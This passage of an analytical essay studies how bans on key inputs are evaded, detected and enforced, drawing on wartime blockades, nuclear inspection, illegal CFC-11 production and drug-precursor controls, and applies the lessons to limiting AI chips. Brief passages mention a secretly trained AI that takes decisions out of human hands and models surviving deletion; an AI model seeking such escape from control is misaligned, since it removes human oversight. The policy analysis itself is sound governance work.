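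Before the First World War, Britain grew only 35 percent of the calories it needed and Germany grew 80 percent. The German navy calculated that by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month it could starve Britain out of the war within six months. In April 1917 its submarines sank more than 850,000 tons. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) describes how Britain avoided starvation. Convoys reduced the sinkings, and American shipyards replaced many of the lost ships, but Britain also reduced its need for shipping. It bought more from North America and less from Australia and Asia, so each ship could make more voyages. It built less, which reduced imports of timber and iron, and made fewer goods for export, which reduced imports of raw materials. Farmers ploughed up grassland because a field of grain or potatoes feeds more people than the livestock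 it could support. Imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917, but the average diet stayed above the requirement of 3,300 calories a day for an adult man.

Olson found the same thing when he studied the bombing of Germany. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. This had almost no effect on war production. Manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do, and the country quickly rebuilt the capacity it needed at sites that were harder to bomb.

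Olson's argument is about countries, which have many uses for each good. A forbidden project may have only one use for a good, but it can draw on any supply the country frees up by giving up other uses.

### Germany's synthetic nitrates

The best-known case of substitution under blockade is nitrogen, which factories need to make fertilizer and explosives such as TNT. Before 1914 the main source was saltpetre, a mineral from the deserts of northern Chile. Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s and more than half in 1913 (Bastias Saavedra, 2014, *Nitrate*). The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in 1903 that if one great power could block exports from Chile's few harbours, its opponent would be almost incapable of fighting.

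Germany was Chile's largest customer for most of the years before the war. Travis gives a newspaper's breakdown of the nitrogen Germany used in 1913:

| Source | Tons of nitrogen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean saltpetre | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonia from gasworks | 92,000 | 41% |
| Cyanamide, made by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate, made with electric arcs | 4,500 | 2% |
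| Ammonia made directly from nitrogen and hydrogen | 4,000 | 2% |

On 8 December 1914 the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron near the Falkland Islands, and Germany received no saltpetre directly from Chile for the rest of the war. Its share of Chilean exports fell from 33 percent in 1913 to zero in every year from 1915. Germany's stocks, including more than 20,000 tons that the Belgian army had left in Antwerp, were far too small for a long war.

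Germany's chemists already knew how to get nitrogen from the air. In July 1909 Fritz Haber had shown BASF a small apparatus that combined nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia. BASF's Carl Bosch took four years to scale it up to a factory. His first reactors burst because hydrogen seeped into the steel and made it brittle. In 1911 he solved this by lining the steel with soft iron. The first plant, at Oppau on the Rhine, opened in September 1913 and made 20 tons of ammonia a day. Making explosives also required turning the ammonia into concentrated nitric acid, a step nobody had yet perfected on a large scale.

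The German government acted before the blockade was complete. The chemist Emil Fischer recommended large-scale production on 1 October 1914, and in January 1915 the government agreed to pay BASF a subsidy of six million marks. BASF began making concentrated nitric acid that May, five months after the battle. When platinum, the usual catalyst for this step, ran short because it came from Russia, BASF used a mixture of iron and bismuth instead. In May 1916 the company started building a second ammonia works at Leuna, in central Germany, which sent out its first tank wagons eleven months later.

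By the end of the war Oppau and Leuna were together making 650 tons of ammonia a day, equivalent to about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year. That was more than the 116,000 tons Germany had obtained from Chile in 1913. Munitions makers also relied heavily on cyanamide for much of the war, though the Haber-Bosch process gets most of the credit. German output of cyanamide rose from about 30,000 tons in 1914 to an annual rate of nearly 600,000. In 1918 the chemical firm Hoechst, which used ammonia from cyanamide as well as from Oppau, was making 375 tons of nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140.

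Bastias Saavedra cites a historian's judgement that without synthetic nitrogen, a shortage of munitions would have cost Germany the war by 1915. The blockade also permanently harmed the input's suppliers. *Nitrogenous Fertilisers in Germany* (Strotmann, 2021) describes the result as an almost entirely new domestic industry. After the war, synthetic nitrates replaced Chilean saltpetre as the world's main source of nitrogen.

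Germany's munitions makers replaced their cheapest source of nitrogen, but they still needed nitrogen itself, which makes up nearly four-fifths of air and is therefore available everywhere. Controllers can easily mistake control of the most convenient source of an input for control of the input itself. The five months between the battle and BASF's first nitric acid understate how long substitution takes, because Haber had begun working on ammonia in 1904 and the war greatly expanded a process that already existed.

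### Where substitution failed

The same blockade also shows the limits of substitution. Germany did not make enough nitrogen for both munitions and fertilizer, and it put munitions first. German farms produced less per hectare because they were short of fertilizer and of the men and horses the army had taken. Broadberry and Vonyó attribute 72 percent of the fall in German food consumption to lower domestic production and 28 percent to the loss of imports.

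The German government made matters worse by capping the prices of some foods, which led farmers to produce others instead. By April 1915 it had also ordered the slaughter of nine million pigs because they were eating scarce grain. People realized only later that the farms needed the manure. Germany had little success replacing imported oil with benzene, a by-product of turning coal into coke, and was critically short of fuel throughout the war.

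Germany's oil supply failed again in the Second World War, and Olson gave this as his own example of the limits of substitution. The country had no large oil reserves and had built plants to make synthetic oil. In the summer of 1944 Allied bombers hit those plants repeatedly, and in August Germany lost access to the Romanian oilfields. Supply fell below consumption and never recovered. By December the German army's plan for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel.

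Olson thought that cutting off a good did little harm mainly when the country was rich and the cut was partial, because enough remained for the most important uses. Germany could make shells without Chilean nitrate because it could get nitrogen from the air, which nobody could blockade. But it could not keep its army running once its enemies had attacked both its oil supply and the substitute for oil. Anyone who wants to deny an input for long must therefore also control its substitutes, including those that nobody makes while the original is cheap.

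### A need that shrinks

An input can have no substitute at all and still lose its power to restrain, because people learn to do the same thing with less of it. Suppose that an activity now requires R units of the input, that an actor has B units, and that the requirement falls by a factor f each year. After t years the requirement is R / f^t. Setting this equal to B gives the time the actor has to wait:

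years to wait = ln(R / B) / ln f

If a project needs 1,000 machines and the requirement halves every year (f = 2), an actor with 100 machines must wait ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3 years. The requirement falls to 500, 250 and 125 over the first three years and drops below 100 early in the fourth.

| Yearly factor f | Actor has a tenth of the requirement | Actor has a hundredth | Actor has a thousandth |
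|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 231 years | 463 years | 694 years |
| 1.1 | 24 years | 48 years | 72 years |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |

Because the formula is logarithmic, making the control ten times as strict, by leaving the actor with 10 machines instead of 100, adds only a fixed number of years to the wait, which is 3.3 years if the requirement halves every year. Slowing the improvement in technique does much more. For a ban to last a thousand years against an actor with a thousandth of the requirement, f must be no higher than about 1.007, an improvement of 0.7 percent a year. A ban on the input would probably need to be paired with a ban on research into using it more efficiently, which is much harder to enforce because the research may need only people and ordinary computers. Algorithmic progress makes this a particular problem for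 chips, and AI systems that speed up research could push f higher still.

The formula assumes that the requirement can fall forever at the same rate, but many savings happen only once. Germany's 20 percent saving of gas corresponds to an f of 1.25, which would cut consumption to a tenth in about ten years if the country could repeat it every year. Part of that saving came from people turning down their thermostats, and they can't keep turning them down further each year. Some requirements also have a minimum that no technique can lower. A ton of ammonia, for example, always contains about 820 kilograms of nitrogen. If the minimum is higher than the amount the actor has, waiting for better techniques will never make that amount enough. An input with a high physical minimum is far better suited to a long reflection than one whose requirement can keep falling as techniques improve.

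### How many leaks a control can survive

Hardly any control stops everything. During the First World War, Germany's neutral neighbours passed on goods from overseas, including some from Britain itself. In the first six months, the share of British exports going to the northern neutrals doubled and their share of British re-exports trebled. The Allies tightened the blockade repeatedly, and American exports to Denmark and the Netherlands fell by more than 90 percent after the United States joined the war. Even so, German imports in 1917 were 39 percent of their 1913 level. A blockade that leaks this much can weaken a country that needs millions of tons of supplies, but it could not stop a determined government from getting a small quantity of anything.

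Leakage matters less when the forbidden activity needs more units. Suppose guards have a 99 percent chance of intercepting each smuggled unit, independently of the others. If smugglers send 100 units, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, so the control will probably fail if the activity needs only one unit. If the activity needs a thousand units, smugglers would have to send about 100,000, and a few units can get through without the control failing.

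Leaks also accumulate. If 10 units get through every year and last indefinitely, a smuggler who needs 1,000 has them after a century. If the requirement falls by a factor of 1.1 each year, the smuggler has enough after only 18 years, when the stock and the requirement are both about 180. Controllers are better off if the input wears out. If each smuggled unit lasts five years, the stock never exceeds 50, and the requirement takes about 31 years to fall that far.

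## Attempts to get round the control can be seen

A leak does the most harm when nobody notices it. If the controllers learn that ten chips a year are going missing, they can look for the thief and tighten the rules. If they don't, they may not learn of the forbidden project until it is finished. They need to detect the bypass itself, early enough to stop it and clearly enough that other governments agree on what they have seen.

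*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for danger signals that were "unambiguous and reliable" and that came early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. The United States had two kinds of evidence of the Soviet bomb, and each met only one of these requirements. The calcium shipments from Bitterfeld pointed to a large programme well before the first Soviet test, but CIA analysts explained them away. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust within a week of the test. This evidence was clear, but the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

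### The "red light" argument

The committee proposed to get such signals by changing what counts as a violation. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector learns very little from finding a mine. To prove a violation, he must follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor and show that somebody means to make a bomb from it, although most of the same steps lead to a power station. If only an international agency may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, and nobody has to wait for evidence of what its owner intends. The committee called such a violation a "red light".

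The argument also covers later steps. If only the agency may build reactors that make plutonium, a country that starts building one has broken the rule, whatever it says the reactor is for. The committee thought the clearest possible warning would be a country interfering with one of the agency's own plants.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that a government might camouflage a mine or put it somewhere remote. But it argues that a programme big enough to be a threat would need so many large and unusual operations between the mine and the bomb that nobody could hide the whole effort. If the agency suspected secret work in a place it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in.

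The agency's own research would help inspectors, who can't search intelligently for a device whose principle they have never heard of. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium-235 for the first bombs, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The committee thought such plants would probably always be like that, but warned that this was "not a law of nature".

The red light works only where there is a firm line between forbidden and permitted activities, and the committee's line was shaky. It relied on "denaturing", a treatment meant to keep power-station fuel out of bombs. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that after 25 years nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice. Without it, a national power reactor becomes ambiguous again. The agency must either forbid the reactor, which makes the plan much harder for countries to accept,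 or go back to judging what its owners intend.

### Inspecting what is allowed

The committee first looked for a way to make inspection alone work, but gave up, partly for practical reasons. It cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, including the whereabouts of scientists and probably of students. The committee doubted that able people would want such dreary work, and it expected the inspected countries to resent so many foreigners asking questions. But Wu writes that General Groves and James Conant, the president of Harvard, feared that the plan played down inspection too much.

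Governments later chose inspection anyway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, leaves reactors and enrichment plants in national hands and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check how countries use them. In 1972 Wu observed that the agency's inspectors paid more attention to the processing and use of nuclear fuel than to mining, where the committee had wanted the first warning to come. The system has worked better than the committee would have predicted, since most of the treaty's members have never tried to build a bomb. But Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts that Iraq and North Korea were both found out in the early 1990s. Secret enrichment plants remain especially hard for inspectors to find.

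Anyone who writes a rule for another input, such as advanced chips, faces the same choice. If a rule forbade gathering more than a certain number of these chips in one place, any larger collection would be a violation. A rule about which programs people may run on the chips would require inspectors to enter thousands of lawful data centres and judge what each was doing. The first rule is far easier to enforce, but it forbids a great deal of harmless work.

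### Repeated looks

Even a poor method of detection can become a good one if inspectors use it often enough. If each look has a chance p of revealing a violation, and the looks are independent, then after n looks

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation each quarter, they have about a 34 percent chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.9^4) and about an 88 percent chance within five years (1 − 0.9^20).

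However, a look only helps if it comes early enough. If a secret project takes two years and other countries need one year to stop it, they must detect it in the first year, and their chance of doing so is 34 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent with four looks would require a 53 percent chance of detection at each look.

The formula supports the committee's point about the number of steps between a mine and a bomb. If a violator must hide five separate undertakings, each with the same 10 percent chance of discovery per quarter, inspectors have twenty opportunities to detect a violation in the first year instead of four, and an 88 percent chance of finding at least one undertaking in that time.

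The looks are often not independent, so assuming they are overstates the chance of detection. A plant deep inside a mountain, for example, may be hidden from every satellite for the same reason. If there is a 20 percent chance that the violator has hidden the site too well for the method to reveal it at all, the chance of detection within five years falls from 88 to 70 percent, and further looks can never raise it above 80. A different kind of evidence, such as a defector or an odd shipment of chemicals, would help more than another hundred satellite images.

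### False alarms

Inspecting more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose one of 5,000 similar sites is breaking the rule, and the test wrongly flags 2 percent of the sites that comply. A single round of testing then gives 4,999 × 0.02 ≈ 100 false alarms. Even if the test always detects the site breaking the rule, each alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being right.

If inspectors repeat the test every quarter and its errors are random, about a third of the innocent sites (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent) will come under suspicion at least once in five years. Governments would soon start to ignore alarms, and a violator could plausibly claim that its own alarm was false. A second, independent test with the same error rate would cut the 100 false alarms to about two. But the second test may well be a visit, in which case the controllers would need the right to make about a hundred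 visits each round.

The red light reduces this problem because it leaves fewer lawful sites that look like violations. With 50 such sites instead of 5,000, the same test gives about one false alarm per round. Some would remain even under a complete ban. Vanadium, a metal used in steel, comes partly from the same ores as uranium, so a vanadium mine could still raise a false alarm or hide a real violation.

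### The banned refrigerant CFC-11

One of the best-documented discoveries of a secret violation concerns CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. It destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has ratified, came to require developed countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010. Emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

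CFC-11 is unusually easy to monitor. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the gas has no significant natural source and stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years, long enough to spread around the world. Two networks measure it independently, at stations from the Arctic to the South Pole. But the instruments measure gas in the air, whereas the treaty bans production. Old foam still leaks CFC-11 lawfully, and in 2008 existing products held about 1.4 million tonnes. Anyone making new CFC-11 could therefore pass off the emissions as leaks from old foam.

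Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but only half as fast between 2015 and 2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air carrying other industrial gases from eastern Asia had begun to carry extra CFC-11.

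Montzka and colleagues considered innocent explanations for the apparent rise. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of it, but in their simulations the gap between the hemispheres grew only if emissions did. Old foam was an unlikely source because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. Demolished buildings should have released the gas first in the rich countries that had used most of it, yet American emissions had fallen. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

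Finding the source required stations closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which catch plumes from the mainland. The researchers simulated the paths of the plumes with weather data, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They found that eastern China was emitting around 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. According to UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, this was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest because too few regions have stations downwind, but a later study also pointed to western and tropical Asia.

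The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, surveyed foam companies in China. According to its report *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, more than 85 percent of them confirmed using CFC-11. Chinese authorities found far too little to explain the emissions.

| Period | Global emissions, tonnes a year | What the world knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | 54,000 | Emissions were not falling as expected, for reasons nobody could explain |
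| 2014–2016 | 67,000 | No public report of a violation |
| 2018 | 70,000 | Scientists reported the rise in May, and the treaty's members ordered an inquiry in November |
| 2019 | 52,000 | Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China |

The violation lasted about five years before anyone reported it publicly, but emissions were back to their earlier level about a year later. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the fall to eastern China, with a wide margin of error. China had tightened its monitoring and enforcement. Publicity may not explain the whole fall, because eastern China's emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 began to fall in about 2016 and 2017, before the discovery became public. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found that emissions of one of these chemicals, the related gas CFC-12,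 have continued to decline.

The extra emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes by 2019 and will delay the ozone layer's recovery worldwide by roughly 0.4 to 1.3 years. The treaty could survive five years of undetected emissions because the damage built up slowly and stopping the emissions limited it. If somebody secretly trained an AI system that could take decisions out of human hands, finding out five years later would be useless.

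Scientists still disagree about how much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions came from new production. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (2025) attributes part of it to old stocks. Emissions that can be traced to a region may not come from a breach of the controls. Choi, Western and colleagues (2026) traced growing emissions of halon-2402, an ozone-depleting chemical used to fight fires, to Japan and the Vladivostok region of Russia. They think it is probably escaping from old stocks, because the emissions come from areas with ship-repair yards, petrochemical works and military decommissioning sites.

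### Signatures that are hard to suppress

A signature is hardest to hide when it comes from the physics of the activity rather than from how people carry it out. Heat is the best example. A machine turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which its owner can spread out or carry off in a river but can't eliminate. This heat helps anyone looking for large hidden data centres or unexplained power use, and infrared satellites can detect a rocket's exhaust.

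Size is a less dependable sign because it often depends on the method in use at the time. A better method may fit into a smaller building, as the committee feared at Oak Ridge, and a project that needs less of the input usually also gives off less heat.

Chemical traces are useful when a little of the material always escapes and nothing else produces it. Even then, a small violation can be hard to distinguish from lawful emissions. The margin of error on the rise in CFC-11 emissions was 5,000 tonnes a year, so a factory making a few hundred tonnes would probably not have shown up in the global measurements.

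People can also expose a secret project. Suppose each person who knows about it has one chance in a thousand per year of giving it away. A project with 100 such people has about a 10 percent chance of exposure in a year, and one with 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. With 10,000, exposure is almost certain. The 100-person project also reaches 63 percent if it lasts ten years. Governments can reduce this risk by telling most workers very little. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making, but Soviet spies still learned about it long before the public did.

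### After detection

Detection deters a government from violating an agreement only if the government fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument about a proposed ban on nuclear tests in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960).

Suppose a violator gains G if the project succeeds and loses L if others stop it. Let d be the chance that they detect it in time and r the chance that they then respond effectively. The violator has reason to hold back only if

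d × r × L > (1 − d × r) × G.

With an 88 percent chance of detection but only a 30 percent chance of an effective response, d × r is about 26 percent, so the loss would have to be nearly three times the gain to deter anyone. If the other countries merely restore the situation before the agreement, the loss L is zero and cheating is always worth trying. Roberts quotes Iklé's summary of the cheater's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé thought the injured countries must be visibly ready to go further, by paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race.

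He doubted that they would. A government may not want to spoil its other plans by punishing a violation it can no longer undo, and people around the world forget quickly. Roberts adds that countries care mostly about violations near them. For example, Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

Governments can also avoid acting by disputing the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to persuade many American allies, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged their trust in later American accusations. The evidence on CFC-11 was easier to accept because two independent networks had found the same rise and scientists from several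 countries had published the measurements. Letting somebody else confirm an alarm would help controllers persuade others to act on it.

It also helped that the violators were companies, so the Chinese government could act against them without giving up anything it valued much. Nobody has such authority over a government that breaks the rule itself. According to the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, sanctions helped bring North Korea to a deal in 1994 after its nuclear programme was discovered, but the country tested a bomb in 2006.

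## Building around the control takes longer than stopping the attempt

Governments that are willing to punish a violation may still act too late. They have to notice the attempt, agree on what to do and stop it before the violator has its own supply or a working substitute. If these steps take three years, the governments will be in time to stop a violator that needs ten years but not one that needs two.

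### What slows the response

Noticing an attempt can take most of the available time. Factories made CFC-11 illegally for about five years before anyone reported it. Agreeing on a response takes longer when more governments must consent, when they can dispute the evidence, or when acting would hurt their trade or risk a war. How long it then takes to stop the project depends on the method. Cutting off supplies works only while the project still needs deliveries, and sanctions may take years. Bombers can destroy a plant in a night, but its builders still know how to build it and will probably build the second one faster. The controllers may therefore have to stop the project several times, with less time on each occasion.

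For some activities, control becomes much harder once the attempt has succeeded. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett points out that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Controllers who act only after training has ended would have to watch every small group of chips that could run it.

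*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 also sought time to respond, but for a different response. If a country seized the international atomic plants on its territory, the United States could take over those on its own and prepare for atomic war. That might have protected the United States from a surprise attack, but catching up with the violator is no use during a long reflection, because the restraint ends once both sides are making bombs.

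Controllers need a wide margin because they can only guess how long a bypass will take. General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb, and it needed four. A five-year response would have looked safe by his forecast but come too late. Barnett sees the same difficulty with AI, where nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many.

### Stockpiles

A stockpile lets an actor continue the activity while building around the control. If the actor holds S units and uses c units a year, the stock lasts S / c years. When that is longer than the build-around time, the ban never interrupts the activity. Half-processed material also reduces the work that remains, which is why estimates of Iran's time to a bomb depend so heavily on how much partly enriched uranium it holds. If the forbidden project needs only a fixed quantity, an actor that already has that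 much doesn't have to build anything.

Barnett warns that governments that expect a ban might stockpile AI chips before a worldwide agreement takes effect and keep them where inspectors can't go, such as in military data centres. Years of negotiation would give them plenty of time to do this. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, whether or not they ever decide on a ban.

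### The parts of build-around time

An actor that wants its own supply has to do several kinds of work, some of which can overlap.

| Part | What takes the time | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finding a method that works | Teams can try several methods at once |
| Tacit skill | Learning by practice what no manual explains | Staff can train in a pilot plant during construction |
| Machine tools | Making the equipment that the plant needs | Toolmakers can start once the design is mostly settled |
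| Construction | Putting up the plant and connecting its power | Builders can start before research ends, at some risk |
| Ramp-up | Finding faults and reaching full output | Very little, since it needs a working plant |

Steps done one after another take the sum of their times. Steps done at the same time take as long as the slowest, and rival methods take as long as the quickest one that works. Suppose research takes five years, training staff three, making tools three, construction four and ramp-up two. Done one after another, these steps take 17 years. If the training and toolmaking happen during construction, the total falls to 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 years. If construction also starts two years before the research is finished, the total falls to nine.

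The Manhattan Project saved time in all these ways. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) explains that every route to a bomb needed the basic physics, a major political commitment and a supply of natural uranium, but the explosive could be either uranium-235 or plutonium. The United States pursued both and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other. It also tried all the main methods of separating uranium-235 in parallel. At Oak Ridge, work began on the gas diffusion plant before anyone had made a satisfactory filter for it. This haste was expensive, as the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

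Construction was a much larger part of the project than the physicists' fame suggests. Gas diffusion took 27 percent of the budget, and 89 percent of that went to building the plant.

None of this work could start until somebody decided to pay for it. Ord recounts that the American programme spent three years in a badly run committee with few resources. Over the next three years the government spent $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times the $15 million it had spent before. Estimates of build-around time that begin with a fully funded project leave out this delay, but a ban may end the delay by prompting a government to fund the work.

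Know-how is the hardest part to buy or steal. The 1946 committee distinguished theoretical knowledge, which a person can write down, from know-how, which comes only from making the thing. It thought theory would help a rival drop unworkable methods and take more steps in parallel. This might save "a year or so", or no significant time, in a programme that would still take many years. Similarly, India had to develop a rocket engine that Russia had agreed to teach it to make.

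A new method can make all these estimates wrong. Ord describes how American, British and Soviet teams gave up during the war on using centrifuges to separate uranium. Small teams later made them work with fairly minor changes based on existing engineering, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. An assumption made in 1945 that any rival would need a plant like Oak Ridge would have been correct for only a few years.

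### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Researchers have rarely been able to measure how quickly people recover from losing an input. One exception is a study of the illegal market for methamphetamine, a stimulant that producers at the time made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are used in cold and allergy medicines. Small laboratories can make the drug, but these ingredients come from large, complex factories, so their supply was concentrated.

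In mid-1995 the US government acted against two large suppliers selling these chemicals to drug producers. The US Department of Justice reported seizing more than 25 metric tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three companies between May and December. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the California market before and after the action, using records of drug purchases, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of arrestees.

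| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 percent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35 percent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
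| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 percent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Judged by price alone, the shortage ended more than a year before purity recovered.

The study also checked whether drug use was falling generally. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so something specific to methamphetamine must have happened. The exact cause is less certain, because new federal limits on ephedrine tablets came into force the same year. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray list similar falls in hospital admissions under those limits. The two measures probably worked together, and the timing makes it hard to separate their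 effects.

The market recovered because producers found other sources. They turned to substitute chemicals and diverted shipments from distributors at home and abroad, according to the Office of Justice Programs. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) traces the same pattern over two decades. Congress regulated the bulk powder in 1988, ephedrine tablets in 1993 and larger sales of cold medicine in 1996, with an exception for blister packs. Each time, producers switched to whatever was still unregulated. When 35 states restricted cold medicine sales between 2004 and 2006, the number of laboratories fell by 36 percent, but consumption and price did not clearly change, probably because more of the drug came from Mexico.

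Controls on other drug ingredients have lasted longer. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 37 of them and judged 14 effective, for periods ranging from four months to more than seven years. In 1989 the United States regulated potassium permanganate, which is used to refine cocaine, and the effect lasted one or two years. The most durable control came in 2006, when it regulated sodium permanganate, which can be used instead. The price of cocaine doubled, and several measures of supply and use had hardly recovered five to eight years later. If the result is right, the 2006 control lasted because it covered the substitute. Giommoni and colleagues want more evidence, since a real shortage in South America should have shown up in every country that imports cocaine.

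This is weak evidence about how fast a state could build its own industry. The four months in California were the time it took buyers to find other sellers. Nobody had to build an ephedrine factory, because plenty of factories were already making the chemical for medicine. A ban that every factory obeyed would have been much harder for drug producers to get around. A state can also fund a project for 20 years, train engineers and guard the site with an army, while a drug producer must hide from the police. But a state's project is much larger and easier to see, and other governments can threaten its trade. The study is better evidence that controllers can easily mistake a severe shortage for a lasting one. The 1995 action looked like a complete success in its first months, and Dobkin and Nicosia themselves attribute its success to an unusually concentrated supply, in a passage that Shostack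 quotes in *It’s hard to change a market*.

### Synthetic rubber

The United States had to build around the loss of most of its natural rubber during the Second World War. Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon held nearly all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, calculates that this deprived the United States of 97 percent of its natural rubber. About 70 percent of the country's rubber went into tyres, which could not be made from any other material.

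The American rubber stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,152 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). The country had used 781,259 in 1941, so at that rate the stock would have lasted less than ten months. On 26 March the government and the rubber companies agreed on a common formula for synthetic rubber, and according to TIME magazine the new programme produced its first rubber in May. The government took control of around 51 plants, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). Output of the main type, GR-S, rose quickly after a very slow first year.

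| Year | Output of GR-S, tons | Compared with natural rubber used in 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | 0.5% |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 23% |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 86% |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 97% |

The first year's output would have covered less than two days of consumption at the 1941 rate. During the war, TIME predicted that more than a million tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds would be made in 1944. That was too optimistic, but the country went from almost nothing to 670,000 tons in two years, so it had clearly built a substitute for the supply it had lost.

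It could do this in two years because most of the research was finished. *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, a history by the Library of Congress, traces the patents to the early 1920s, when Standard Oil and the German company IG Farben acquired them jointly. Goodyear made synthetic rubber a full-time research project in 1933 and tested a tyre four years later. In August 1940 companies gave the government preliminary plans for plants to make 100,000 tons a year. The two years after Singapore fell went mainly to building plants and increasing production, which cost about as much as the atomic bomb. A country that still had to do the research would have needed far longer.

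Manufacturers also still needed natural rubber, because they had to blend it with synthetic rubber in almost every product and could not use synthetic at all in some. The United States imported 583,053 tons of natural rubber from 1942 to 1945, little more than half of what it had imported in 1941 alone, and by the end of 1944 its stock was down to 93,650 tons. Field concludes that the country would have run out that year if an American and British board had not diverted rubber to it from Ceylon, the one large Asian producer still in Allied hands. Japan had captured 97 percent of the supply, and the remaining 3 percent helped keep American factories running until synthetic plants could provide most of the rubber they needed.

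Japan also could not do anything about the new plants once it knew of them, so it would have lost the race however long they took to build. The Allies did far better against Germany's synthetic oil, even though it was already in production, because their bombers could reach the plants.

### Denial as a reason to invest

Cutting off an input gives the target a strong reason to make its own. American rubber is a clear example, because warnings had achieved so little before the cutoff. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1958), a study for the US Senate, reports that in 1939 military and political circles had apparently given no thought to producing an adequate substitute at home. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, thought a cutoff unlikely and was reluctant to pay for more than small experimental plants. When a fire destroyed at least 15,000 tons of the stockpile in October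 1941, he reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured. Within weeks of the fall of Singapore, the government was committed to building a whole synthetic rubber industry.

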